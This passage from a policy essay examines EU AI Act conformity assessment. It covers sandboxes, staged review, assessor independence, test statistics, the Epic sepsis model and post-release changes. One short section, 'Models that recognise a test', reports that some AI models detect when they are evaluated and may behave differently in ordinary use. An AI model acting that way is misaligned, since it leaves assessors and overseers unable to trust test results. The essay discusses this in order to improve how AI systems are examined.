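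No notified body reads the exit report for a CV-screening tool, but the provider can use it as evidence in its own assessment and show it to the authorities later. In the sandbox, an outsider would still examine the tool before release, which does not happen under internal control.

### Whether sandboxes come early enough, and for whom

The Act's definition of a sandbox includes development and training, so a developer could enter before choosing its data, but in practice many will enter later. Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, cites OECD advice that sandboxes are most useful at technology readiness levels 7 to 9. On that nine-point scale, a prototype at level 7 already works in realistic conditions, and by then the team has usually trained at least one model. The Commission's draft also makes a proposal's maturity a selection criterion.

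Applying also takes time, because the draft gives authorities up to three months to answer and the two sides must then agree on a plan. If the camera company applied in January, it might not hear back until April. It could wait until then to choose its training faces, or go ahead and show the authority a data set it had already used.

Ahern's main worry is that national sandboxes may interpret the Act differently and that developers may then choose the most lenient one. Ahern calls on the Commission and the AI Board, where the member states are represented, to prevent this with common rules and guidance. Marcelin (2026) shares this worry in *AI regulatory sandboxes*, a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, and adds that some national authorities may have more resources than others.

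Capacity is also a problem. Supervisors need technical knowledge, legal knowledge and an understanding of fundamental rights, and they must involve other regulators, such as data protection authorities. Sandboxes in finance have taken a lot of staff time and helped few firms. Spain, the only member state with a working AI sandbox in mid-2025, accepted 12 of 44 applicants. One entered a tool that checks job applications against the requirements of a post. Other companies can benefit indirectly from the guide for providers that AESIA developed within the Spanish pilot.

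Companies may also be reluctant to enter a sandbox. They may have to reveal trade secrets to an authority that also deals with their competitors. They may also expose faults they would rather correct quietly, and the authority must inform the AI Office if it suspends a project. In return, companies get advice and an exit report, but no certificate. They are protected from administrative fines under the Act if they keep to the plan and follow the authority's guidance in good faith, but they remain liable for harm to third parties. Other sandboxes can offer more. On 4 December 2026, The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* reported new common principles for sandboxes in general, under which participants may receive temporary exemptions from legal requirements.

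Ahern reports anecdotal evidence that large firms may prefer to use their own lawyers and testers. If so, sandboxes will mostly serve start-ups and small companies, which already get priority.

Ahern wrote this analysis when the Spanish pilot had only just begun and based it on the law, public documents and experience in finance, so it identifies likely problems but does not measure them. Studies have linked financial sandboxes to more venture investment, but that is weak evidence that supervisors found faults companies would have missed.

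### Testing in real-world conditions

A provider can also test an unreleased system on real people without entering a sandbox. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 60* page, it must submit a testing plan to the market surveillance authority and get its approval. If the authority does not answer within 30 days, the plan counts as approved, unless national law rules out tacit approval. The test can last up to six months, and the provider can extend it by up to another six.

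The Omnibus extended this option from the sensitive uses in Annex III to products in Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices and toys. According to the text published by the Future of Life Institute, a new Article 60a lets member states create similar schemes for Section B products, such as cars, in which the provider must agree on a testing plan with an authority.

People who take part in a test must normally give informed consent. Article 61, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, requires the provider to date and document that consent and give each person a copy. The system's decisions must also be reversible, and authorities may inspect a test without notice.

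Suppose the maker of the CV-screening tool tested it alongside recruiters at employers in smaller towns. The recruiters might notice its erratic rankings of applicants with vocational qualifications before anyone missed out on a job because of them. This is an advantage over an assessment on paper. But the team would already have trained the model, so it would still have to collect new data and retrain it. The authority approves a plan for testing the tool safely on people and has no duty to examine the choice of training data. If it lets the 30 days pass, it may not have examined anything.

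### Approving a project in stages

Neither route guarantees that an outsider examines the data before training begins. Staged review would, because the outsider approves the plan, then the data, then the trained system. After each stage the team must stop, at what engineers call a hold point, until the outsider approves the work.

| Stage | What the team submits | What the outsider decides | What waits for approval |
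|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | Intended purpose, expected users, main risks, metrics and pass marks | Would this plan reveal the most serious failures? | Data collection |
| Data | Data sets, their sources, the sources the team rejected | Do the data suit the people the system will affect? | Training of the final model |
| Trained system | Model, test results, documentation, list of changes since the earlier stages | Does the system meet the pass marks and the law? | Release |

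For the CV-screening tool, the outside assessor would read in the plan that the company wants to sell it nationwide, and would then see that the data came from three large cities. The assessor could reject the data in February, before training began.

The AI Act has no procedure for bringing in outside assessors before a system's design is fixed. Under Annex VII, the notified body examines a system whose documentation is complete, and design examinations for medical devices also start from a finished design. Nuclear regulation offers a better model. In Britain's Generic Design Assessment, regulators examine a new reactor design in steps before anyone builds it. In 2009, inspectors assessing the EPR, a French reactor, objected that its computerised control and safety systems were too closely connected. The designers separated them further and added a backup that did not depend on computers.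 The regulators accepted the design in December 2012, years before main construction of the first British EPR began at Hinkley Point.

The inspectors stated the problem and left the designers to propose the solution, which is roughly the distinction Article 31 seems to require. The designers also paid for the regulators' time, but they could not take their application to a more lenient regulator.

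A reactor may run for 60 years, so a five-year design review is tolerable, but an AI team may change its data every week. Hold points at every change would stop the work. They make most sense for a few decisions that are hard to reverse: the intended purpose, the main data sources and the pass marks. The reviewer would approve a particular version of the data and specify which later changes need another review.

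Staged review also weakens independence, even when the outsider gives no advice. An assessor who approved the data in February will find it awkward to report in November that the data were inadequate. Having someone else do the final review would reduce this problem, provided they can read the earlier decisions and are free to overturn them.

### PIP: an assessor who saw too little

A well-known failure outside AI shows how independence can break down. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, made breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical material. The German company TÜV Rheinland was the notified body that assessed PIP's quality system. According to the EU Court of Justice, TÜV Rheinland visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with notice, and never examined PIP's business records or ordered an inspection of the implants. French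 authorities discovered the silicone in 2010, and a French court convicted PIP's founder of fraud in 2013.

A German patient sued TÜV Rheinland, and in February 2017 the Court of Justice ruled that, under the law at the time, notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or read business records. But if a notified body had evidence that a device might not comply, it had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations. The court left the conditions for liability to national law. Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected the patient's claim later in 2017, while a French appeal court found in 2021 that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent.

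The Medical Devices Regulation of 2017 requires an unannounced audit at least once every five years. Annex VII of the AI Act provides for periodic audits but does not mention unannounced ones.

For AI, the PIP case mainly shows that an assessor who reviews procedures by appointment can miss what a company chooses to hide. An AI provider could show an assessor one data set and train on another. The AI Act makes this easier for notified bodies to discover by letting them examine data and run tests. PIP's fraud also took place in production, a phase that software hardly has. The case does not show that involving the assessor earlier would have helped, because PIP would have concealed the silicone anyway. Nor does it show that payment by the manufacturer made TÜV Rheinland less careful, although this is easy to suspect.

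### The 737 MAX: checkers on the maker's payroll

Boeing's 737 MAX bears more directly on whether internal checks can replace external ones. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) may delegate certification work to a manufacturer's employees, who act on the FAA's behalf while the manufacturer still pays them. The FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017. Two of them crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a flight control program called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to false readings from a single sensor.

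A panel of international aviation authorities reported in October 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess it independently. The transport committee of the US House of Representatives found in September 2020 that Boeing employees who represented the FAA had known about a worrying simulator test and had not reported it. A company pilot in that test took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation of MCAS. The committee also published results from Boeing's 2016 survey of these representatives, in which 39% of respondents perceived undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

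An early review does not protect against later design changes that the reviewer doesn't hear about. Boeing made MCAS more powerful and extended it to low speeds after FAA staff had learned of a milder version. In a January 2021 agreement with the US Justice Department, the company admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about the extension to low speeds.

The FAA had relied on delegation for decades while flying became much safer, so the case does not prove that delegation always fails. An error in a recruitment tool is less visible than a crash, so an AI provider might face less pressure to be careful than Boeing did. Some of Boeing's representatives kept quiet despite their legal duty to the FAA, and staff who carry out internal control under the AI Act have no comparable duty to an outside authority. In a December 2020 law, Congress kept delegation but gave the FAA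 a say in who may represent it and introduced penalties for managers who interfere with the representatives' work.

### Choosing, paying and replacing the assessor

A provider that needs a notified body normally chooses it and pays it. The best evidence on this arrangement comes from pollution control in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories hired their own environmental auditors. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) ran a two-year experiment in which some factories were randomly assigned an auditor, who was paid a fixed rate from a central fund. Other inspectors rechecked a sample of their pollution readings, and in the second year the assigned auditors earned more for accurate readings. The assigned auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories they audited then reduced their emissions.

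The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the effect was due to payment alone. Measuring smoke is also simpler than judging whether data are representative, because someone can repeat the measurement and prove the auditor wrong. The experiment still gives good reason to think that assessors are more honest when the company under review can't choose them or withhold their next contract. The company can still pay for the assessment, as it does in British reactor assessments.

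Assigned assessors would therefore be my first choice among the reforms, if enough competent ones existed.

The Act already comes close to this for systems under the AI Office, where the notified body acts on the Commission's behalf. The drawback is that an authority may assign someone who knows little about that type of system.

Rotating assessors keeps them from becoming too familiar with the company they assess. Under the Medical Devices Regulation, a lead auditor should as a rule not audit the same manufacturer for more than three consecutive years. The notified body can stay the same, however, and it still wants to keep its client. A new assessor who arrives halfway through a project also will not know why the team rejected a data source unless somebody wrote it down. It would be better to keep one reviewer for the plan and data stages, and to bring in another for the final review and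 for the company's next system.

In a mixed team, internal auditors follow the project from week to week and an outsider joins at the hold points. The internal auditors could use a method such as SMACTR to gather the records, and the outsider would decide whether the data were good enough for training to begin. It seems essential that the outsider can see the original data, not only the internal auditors' summary, and can report a disagreement to the board or to an authority without the product department's consent. Otherwise the company could use the outsider's name to lend credibility to a review that its own staff controlled.

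Article 31 limits what such a team can do. Internal auditors work for the provider, so they cannot take part in the notified body's assessment, and a notified body that joined the team during development would risk its independence. For the camera company, the team could therefore only prepare for the notified body's decision. For the CV-screening tool, where the law requires no outsider, the outsider's review of the data in February could be the first independent check. That review would be voluntary, so a company that expected unwelcome findings could decide not to arrange it.

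## What an examination before release can and cannot show

Even an independent assessor who starts early may have only a limited number of test cases. How much a system proves by passing every test depends partly on how many tests there were and partly on whether they resemble the conditions in which people will use the system.

### How much a clean result proves

If a system's true failure rate is p, the chance that it gets through n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a clean result, called the 95% upper bound:

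p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n

If the true rate were above the bound, a clean result would happen less than one time in twenty. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) credits Hanley and Lippman-Hand with formalising the bound in 1983. Drug researchers use the 3/n version to bound the rate of side effects that nobody in a trial of n people experienced.

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures per million decisions at that rate |
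|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 95,000 |
| 59 | 5.0% | 50,000 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

These are upper limits, and the true failure rate may be far lower. But a provider that has run 300 trials without a failure cannot rule out 10,000 failures in a million decisions.

The bound is much looser for small groups. For example, a CV-screening tool might be required to place no more than 5% of each group's qualified applicants near the bottom of its ranking. The provider tests it on 300 qualified applicants and none are placed near the bottom, which is well within the limit overall. But if only 30 of them have vocational qualifications, the failure rate for that group could be as high as 9.5%, so the provider has not shown that the tool meets the limit for them. The provider would need to test 59 qualified applicants from that group with none placed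 near the bottom, or 93 with one.

*CORE-RL* (2026), a paper on certifying AI systems that learn by trial and error, accepts 90% confidence. At that level, 45 trials without a failure are enough to support a claim that the failure rate is at most 5%. The paper suggests adding trials only while the early results leave a realistic chance of passing. A provider should fix such a plan in advance, because a provider that keeps testing until the figures look good is more likely to pass by luck.

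An assessor can learn a lot about common faults from a clean test result, but little about rare ones. Kaur considers a model that gives no harmful answers to 520 harmful requests, the number in the public test set AdvBench. If the model's rate of harmful answers is either 1% or 0.5%, this result is about 14 times as likely at the lower rate. If the rate is either 0.1% or 0.05%, the result is only 1.3 times as likely at the lower rate, so it barely helps the assessor tell which is correct.

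Besides running more tests, examiners can choose tests that better distinguish unsafe systems from safe ones. In one of Kaur's illustrations, an attack succeeds against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones. If that attack fails once, the result is as informative as about 4,400 prompts that produce no harm, drawn from an ordinary test set where harm is rare. An attack that works equally well on safe and unsafe systems provides no evidence of safety when it fails, however high its success rate.

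### When the test cases do not resemble use

The bound assumes that the trials are independent and that the test cases have the same mix as the cases in real use. Three hundred CVs that one agency wrote from a single template count as far fewer than 300 independent trials. The second assumption is harder to meet. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) notes that developers often already have test cases whose mix does not match the expected use.

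A simple formula shows the effect. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) divides real cases into those inside the scope the developer tested for and those outside it:

failure rate = (rate inside × share inside) + (rate outside × share outside)

Its example is a detector for stop signs on public streets in Germany. Testing on a representative sample of images from those streets puts an upper limit on the failure rate there, but the second half of the formula disappears only if nobody uses the detector anywhere else.

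The CV-screening tool's test data came from three large cities. If a tenth of real applicants resemble nobody in the test, the 300 clean trials limit the failure rate to about 1% only for the other nine tenths. If the tool fails for 20% of the untested tenth, the overall rate could reach 2.9%, or 29,000 bad rankings in a million. Testing another 3,000 applicants from the same cities would make the result look more certain without reducing failures in the untested group.

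### The Epic sepsis model

The best-known medical example is a model that Epic Systems, an American supplier of hospital software, released in 2018. It calculates each patient's risk of sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs and can kill quickly, every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on 27,697 patients who had 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019. It found an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model 1.

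Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays. At the alert threshold the researchers examined, the model missed 1,709 of these cases, or 67%, although it raised alerts for 18% of all patients. Only about one in eight patients with an alert had sepsis.

Much of the difference seems to come from how Epic and the researchers defined sepsis. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic used cases that hospitals billed as sepsis and dated the onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model's predictions could therefore count as correct even when doctors had already recognised the sepsis. The researchers used clinical criteria and excluded scores that came after a clinician had acted. One of them, Karandeep Singh, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a definition with little clinical value.

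Epic's definition of sepsis was a design decision that an auditor with access to the development records could have questioned before any hospital bought the model. The case is therefore only partly an example of a good model failing in the real world.

Michigan's result was one of many. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three studies of the original model and found an AUC of 0.65, with very large differences between hospitals. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, outside tests have produced AUCs from 0.47, which is worse than guessing, to 0.83, the top of Epic's own range.

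Epic released a revised model in 2022, which hospitals can tune on their own patients' records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated it on 227,091 patient encounters in four health systems. Its AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, in line with the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic reported. The original model's AUC at the same sites was between 0.65 and 0.84. The revision was an improvement, but all four health systems had tuned the model first, so the study cannot show how well it works without tuning.

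False alarms remained common. When each site set the alert threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of alerted patients had sepsis. The threshold needed to catch 60% ranged from 14 to 37 on a scale of 0 to 100, so a hospital that copied another's setting could miss many more patients or give its staff far too many alerts. In August 2025, more than 100 health care organisations were still using the original model.

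The revised model's measured performance also depends on how sepsis is defined. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the model on 198,494 encounters in a Massachusetts hospital group without showing the scores to clinicians. The AUC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three established definitions they used. A provider that is allowed to choose the definition can therefore report a considerably higher AUC without changing the model.

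### Faults that appear only in use

Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, drew on three workshops and 87 papers for the US standards institute NIST. They consider tests before release valuable but find that controlled conditions cannot account for how people and surroundings change. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, go further, arguing that many of the most consequential behaviours emerge only after release. Neither paper measures what share of faults emerges this late, though the mechanisms are well known.

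Local data can differ from the developer's for reasons unrelated to the model. Epic's revised model is unreliable in the first hour of care unless the hospital has run a blood count. Hospitals differ in how quickly they run one, and between 10% and 30% of sepsis cases at the four sites fell within this period of unreliability. An assessor with only the developer's records could not have predicted the figure for a particular hospital.

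Users also change their behaviour in response to a system. Nurses who receive seven false alarms for every real one may start to ignore every alarm. Recruiters who trust a ranking may stop reading after the first ten CVs and miss a good applicant in fortieth place. Other users use a system for purposes the developer never planned for.

Feedback loops arise when a system's output affects the data later used to judge or retrain it. Suppose an employer interviews only the applicants whom a tool ranks highly, and the provider retrains the tool on those who do well in the job. The retraining data then contain no evidence about applicants the tool wrongly ranked low. The sepsis studies have a similar problem. An alert may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and those orders are part of the definition of sepsis, so a model could look more accurate partly because of its own alerts.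 Wong, Currey and colleagues compared sepsis rates before and after the new model arrived and found no significant change, which makes a large effect of this kind less likely.

The fourth source of trouble is **other software**. A hospital's record system may send a diagnostic model dates in the wrong format. A language model may summarise a patient's file for a second model that predicts risk, and leave out something the second model needs. The combined system can fail in these ways even if each component has passed its own tests.

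Published audits rarely examine how the parts of an AI system work together and with their surroundings. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, screened 4,259 documents for such audits and found 58. About two thirds of those proposed a method without applying an existing one. Forty of the 58 assessed technical performance. Six assessed whether connected parts were compatible, five whether each part of a process was complete, and four whether someone had clear authority over decisions.

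Some of the 58 also measured a model's accuracy and presented it as the performance of the whole system. Fewer than a third dealt with general-purpose, generative or multimodal systems, and in those, the model's developer and the company building on it rarely worked together to trace risks between the model and the product. When a provider builds a recruitment tool on another company's model, each company may therefore have tested only its own part.

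Davis and colleagues searched mainly academic databases in November 2024, so the counts leave out newer audits and may understate how much of this work commercial auditors do.

Some faults of this kind can be found before they cause harm. Running a system silently on live data, as the Massachusetts hospitals did, reveals problems with local records and connected software. It cannot show how staff will respond, because nobody acts on the output. Testing in real-world conditions, which the AI Act allows before release, can show some of their responses, but a test of six months or a year may be too short for a feedback loop to develop.

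### What deeper access adds

What an examiner can find before release also depends on how much of the system the examiner can see. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish these levels:

| Access | What the examiner can see or do | What this makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send inputs and read the outputs | Test sets and attacks that need only outputs |
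| Grey-box | See some internal information, such as the probabilities behind an output | Attacks guided by those probabilities |
| White-box | Inspect the whole model and retrain it | Efficient searches for rare failures, study of how the model reaches its outputs, searches for hidden abilities |
| Outside-the-box | Read the training data, code, documentation and internal test results | Tracing a fault to the data or to a design decision, and choosing better tests |

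They argue against relying on outputs alone, first because there are far too many possible inputs to test. Examiners have to guess which inputs matter, and their guesses shape the results. A developer that knows the test cases can correct the outputs for those cases and leave the underlying fault in place. Examiners who see only outputs also cannot tell whether the model itself is safe or a separate filter is blocking its worst answers, which matters if a customer can remove the filter.

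A later paper, *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), makes a stronger case for black-box testing. It treats access to outputs as the minimum for a useful audit, but points out that outputs are concrete evidence of how a particular system behaves, whatever is inside it. Black-box testing also avoids some of the risks of deeper access. Both papers accept that an examiner needs outputs and that outputs are not always enough, but the later one does not settle when an auditor needs more.

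The Michigan researchers could establish from scores and patient records that Epic's sepsis model performed poorly. To explain why, they needed to know how Epic had defined its cases, which is outside-the-box information, but they did not need the model's internal values. This suggests that for a tool with one narrow task, documents and data will often be more useful to an assessor than the model itself. Annex VII of the AI Act also puts documents and data first, with access to the model as a last resort.

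That order is less convincing for systems built on large language models. Casper and colleagues explain that slightly retraining a model can expose abilities that ordinary tests miss, and that white-box searches find unusual failures more reliably. But their paper reviews techniques and does not compare audits of the same high-risk system at different levels of access, so it does not show how many more faults an examiner would find with more access.

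No level of access gives a complete view. Vadlamani and colleagues note that outside researchers and users often notice behaviour that never occurred in a controlled test.

### Models that recognise a test

Tests are also less informative if a system behaves differently when it is being tested. Companies have designed products to do this, as Volkswagen did with software that reduced a diesel car's emissions during official tests. Recent AI models can do it without anyone programming them to. Rao and colleagues report that some models have detected when they were being evaluated, so they may act differently in ordinary use.

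If a model recognises a test and behaves cautiously throughout, each result is weaker evidence of how it will behave in use, and 300 clean trials cannot be counted as 300 independent pieces of evidence. Kaur argues that combining several kinds of test would not solve this, because the same cautious behaviour would determine all the results.

The problem of systems recognising a test mainly concerns those built on capable general-purpose models, because a simple scoring formula for sepsis or creditworthiness cannot do so. A recruitment assistant built on such a model might detect that fifty CVs are identical except for the applicant's name, a common way to test for discrimination. Examiners can make this less likely by mixing test cases into real work or using copies of real inputs. If they have access to the inside of the model, they can also look there for signs of recognition. But a clean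 result from a model that may have recognised the test is weaker evidence than the same result from one that could not.

### Which requirements can be settled before release

The seven requirements for high-risk systems under the AI Act differ a good deal in how far an examiner can settle them in advance:

| Requirement | What an examiner can settle before release | What remains open until people use the system |
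|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | Whether the provider analysed foreseeable risks and tested its remedies | Whether it missed a serious risk, and how often harm occurs |
| Data (Article 10) | Where the data came from and which groups they cover | Whether the people the system affects match them |
| Technical documentation (Article 11) | Whether the file is complete and matches the system | Very little, until the system changes |
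| Logging (Article 12) | Whether the system records the required events | Whether recording still works alongside the deployer's software |
| Transparency (Article 13) | Whether the instructions state the system's accuracy and known limits | Whether deployers follow them |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | Whether a person can override and stop the system | Whether busy staff do so when they should |
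| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15) | Performance on a described sample, with its margin of error, and resistance to known attacks | Performance at each site and over time, and resistance to new attacks |

Documentation and logging are the only requirements that can be nearly settled at release. Article 15 requires appropriate performance throughout a system's lifecycle, which nobody can establish that early. At release, the provider can show how the system performed on particular cases and how the provider will monitor it for a decline, and the Act's monitoring duties cover the rest.

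Most of the items in the middle column can be examined before the system is finished. Accuracy can be measured only after the model is trained, but an early audit can at least check whether the planned test includes enough people from each group to support a conclusion. For a 5% limit, that means at least 59 people per group.

Experience from use does not settle everything in the right-hand column either. COMPAS, a tool that American courts used to estimate the risk of reoffending, had been in use for years when the news organisation ProPublica reported in 2016 that it wrongly labelled Black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones. The developer replied that the tool was fair by another measure, because a given score corresponded to a similar risk of reoffending in both groups. Both sides relied on the same data, and more data would not have resolved the dispute. The developer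 could have chosen between the two measures and justified that choice before release, and an auditor could have examined it then.

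## Changes after release and when a new assessment is due

A conformity assessment applies to one version of a system, and providers of AI software rarely leave a version unchanged for long. Under Article 43(4) of the AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new assessment after a substantial modification. According to the European Commission's page on the article, this applies even if nobody resells the modified system and the current deployer keeps using it.

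Under Article 3(23), a substantial modification is a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment and that affects compliance or modifies the intended purpose. Changes specified in advance therefore do not count. Article 43(4) applies the same rule to systems that continue to learn after release, provided that the technical documentation describes the changes.

*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the Brussels think tank CERRE, adds that planned changes must stay within the limits set in the risk assessment. A plan containing only "we will retrain every quarter" would be weak because it would set no limit on the result of the retraining.

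As of June 2026, the Commission had yet to publish its guidelines on which changes require a new assessment, according to CERRE. The draft guidelines of May 2026 deal only with classification (Bollard, King and colleagues, *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*, 2026). The closest official text is the Commission's Blue Guide, which treats a modified product as new if its performance, purpose or type has changed in a way the original risk assessment did not foresee, and if the hazard is different or the risk higher. Software updates and repairs can count as maintenance if they do not affect compliance.

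### Five changes to the tumour software

Suppose the manufacturer of the diagnostic software that marks suspected tumours on CT scans had it assessed for use on adults and specified no changes in advance.

| Change | Substantial? | Reason | What could alter the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bug fix: the software stops crashing on files from one make of scanner | Probably not | A repair that leaves compliance unaffected is maintenance | The repair also changes which spots the software marks |
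| Retraining on newer scans of the same kind | Doubtful | Accuracy may rise on average and fall for some patients | The original assessment set limits on such shifts |
| New threshold for marking a spot | Doubtful; probably yes if more tumours go unmarked | The balance of errors changes, although the model does not | The original assessment covered a range of thresholds |
| New patient group: children | Yes | The intended purpose changes | Very little |
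| Replaced base model | Probably yes | The earlier test results describe a different model | The manufacturer planned the replacement and fixed the tests it must pass |

Changing the threshold may be more harmful than some of the other doubtful changes, even though it looks the least harmful. Suppose 10,000 scans include 100 with a tumour. At the old threshold, the software marks 90 of the tumours and raises 500 false alarms. Raising the threshold, without changing the code or the training data, cuts the false alarms to 200, but the software then marks only 80 tumours and misses 20 instead of 10.

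Retraining is harder to classify. CERRE discusses a recruitment tool whose owner retrains it on the latest twelve months of applications, which may slightly shift its performance between demographic groups. CERRE does not say whether this change is substantial. It proposes that the guidelines base the decision on whether a change adds functions that raise the risk, or significantly affects performance, bias, robustness or interpretability. The decision then depends largely on how "significantly" is interpreted, and CERRE would like numerical thresholds where feasible.

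A change of patient group is clearly substantial when the software moves from adults to children, but less clearly so when it moves from patients with symptoms to healthy adults at a screening centre. CERRE finds the same difficulty with the uses listed in Annex III. It assumes that a shift from one listed use to another is substantial, but finds it unclear whether the same is true when an employer extends a recruitment tool for entry-level shop jobs to all its vacancies.

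Recital 128 of the Act gives a change of operating system or software architecture as an example of a change that may affect compliance, and replacing the base model seems at least as important. CERRE is more cautious and thinks the need for a new assessment depends on whether the initial assessment anticipated the replacement.

Under the Blue Guide, even after a substantial modification, a manufacturer need not repeat tests or rewrite documents for aspects that the modification doesn't affect. But if the base model is replaced, few of the earlier performance tests would still be valid.

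CERRE generally advises keeping routine updates outside the regime, so that providers don't avoid improving their systems for fear of a new assessment. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the CERRE members that supported the series of papers or gave input to it, and companies that update software often would benefit from this approach. The argument is still reasonable, because a provider that postpones a correction leaves people exposed to the fault.

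### Small updates and changes by others

Judging each update separately can miss small changes that add up. If ten updates each lower the software's accuracy for patients over 70 by half a percentage point, none may look substantial, but together they lower it by five points. CERRE suggests that the AI Office consider a periodic check on whether small updates have added up to a substantial modification. The provider could do much of this work by comparing each new version with the one originally assessed, not just the previous one.

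A change to one AI system can also cause problems in another. CERRE describes a hospital where one system estimates each patient's risk before an operation. A second uses the estimate to suggest doses of anaesthetic, and a third uses it to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward. The first system's provider recalibrates its model on more recent patients, under a plan it declared in advance, and accuracy for elderly patients improves. The update is probably not a substantial modification, and none of the providers has done anything that requires a new assessment. But the alarm system now receives estimates with a different meaning from those its provider tested it on, and it may start to miss patients who are getting worse.

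Under Article 25, a deployer such as a hospital that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider and takes over the duty to have it assessed. The original provider must supply the information and technical access the hospital needs to do this. But CERRE finds no direct duty on the hospital to tell the original provider about the modification, so the original provider might keep treating data from the altered copy as evidence about its own product.

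### The notified body's work after the certificate

If a notified body has certified a system, the provider must tell that body before making any change that could affect the system's compliance or intended purpose, according to the European Commission's text of Annex VII (point 4.7). If the provider discovers that such a change has already occurred, it must report that too. The notified body then decides whether to require a new conformity assessment or to assess the change itself and, if it approves, issue a supplement to the certificate.

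Suppose the company that sells mood-recognition cameras to shops has a certificate and wants to retrain its model on more faces of people over 70. It reports the plan, and the notified body might examine the new data and test results and issue a supplement to the certificate. If the company wanted to replace the whole model, the notified body would more likely ask for a new assessment. The arrangement's one weak point is that the company first judges for itself whether an update could affect compliance, and reports nothing if it concludes that the update could not.

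The notified body also monitors the provider's quality management system after approving it. The provider must report any intended change to that system or to the list of AI systems the approval covers (point 3.4). Under point 5, the notified body carries out periodic audits, writes a report on each, and may run further tests on the AI systems it has certified. The annex doesn't say how often these audits must take place, whereas medical device law requires at least one a year.

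Under Article 44, certificates also expire, after at most four years for systems listed in Annex III and five years for AI in products covered by Annex I. A provider that updated its model every week would release about 200 versions in four years. The provider can have a certificate extended for further periods of the same length, but only after a reassessment, and a supplement expires with the certificate it belongs to. If the notified body finds that a system no longer meets the requirements, it must suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate, unless the provider corrects the fault in time.

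For the tumour software, the medical device procedure governs how changes are reported, and the notified body must approve any that could affect the device's safety or performance.

None of this applies under internal control. The provider of a CV-screening tool has no certificate that could expire, no returning auditor and no duty to report updates. It decides whether a modification is substantial and, if so, carries out the new assessment itself. This makes reassessment cheaper, so the provider has less reason to avoid it. But if the provider wrongly decides that no reassessment is due, outsiders will probably find out only if an authority asks for the records.

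### What monitoring and incident reports feed back

Outsiders may still learn about problems through post-market monitoring and incident reports. Article 72 requires every provider of a high-risk system to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime and to evaluate whether it still complies. Where relevant, this includes how the system interacts with other AI systems, which might reveal the hospital's alarm problem. Most of the information goes to the provider, and authorities receive reports when something has gone seriously wrong.

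| Who reports | What | To whom | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer | Relevant experience from use | Provider | During use |
| Deployer | A serious incident | Provider first, then the importer or distributor and the market surveillance authority | Immediately |
| Provider | A serious incident | Market surveillance authority where it happened | Within 15 days at most, 10 for a death, and 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
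| Provider | A risk to health, safety or fundamental rights | Market surveillance authority, and the notified body that issued a certificate | Immediately |

Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, to property or to the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Unlawful discrimination by a CV-screening tool would therefore count. For medical devices, the AI Act requires reports only of breaches of fundamental rights, because manufacturers already report deaths and injuries under medical device law.

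After an incident, the provider must investigate. Until it has informed the authorities, it may not change the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. A provider that retrains its model every night would need to keep the version that was running when the incident occurred.

These reports depend on someone noticing the harm. A rejected applicant seldom knows how a tool ranked other people, and a tumour that the software missed may not be found for months.

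Monitoring can reveal a problem that does not trigger a new assessment. A substantial modification is a change to the system, so no new assessment is due when a fixed model becomes less accurate because the patients have changed. The provider must still correct the fault under Article 20, and a new assessment is due if that correction is itself a substantial modification.

### American change control plans

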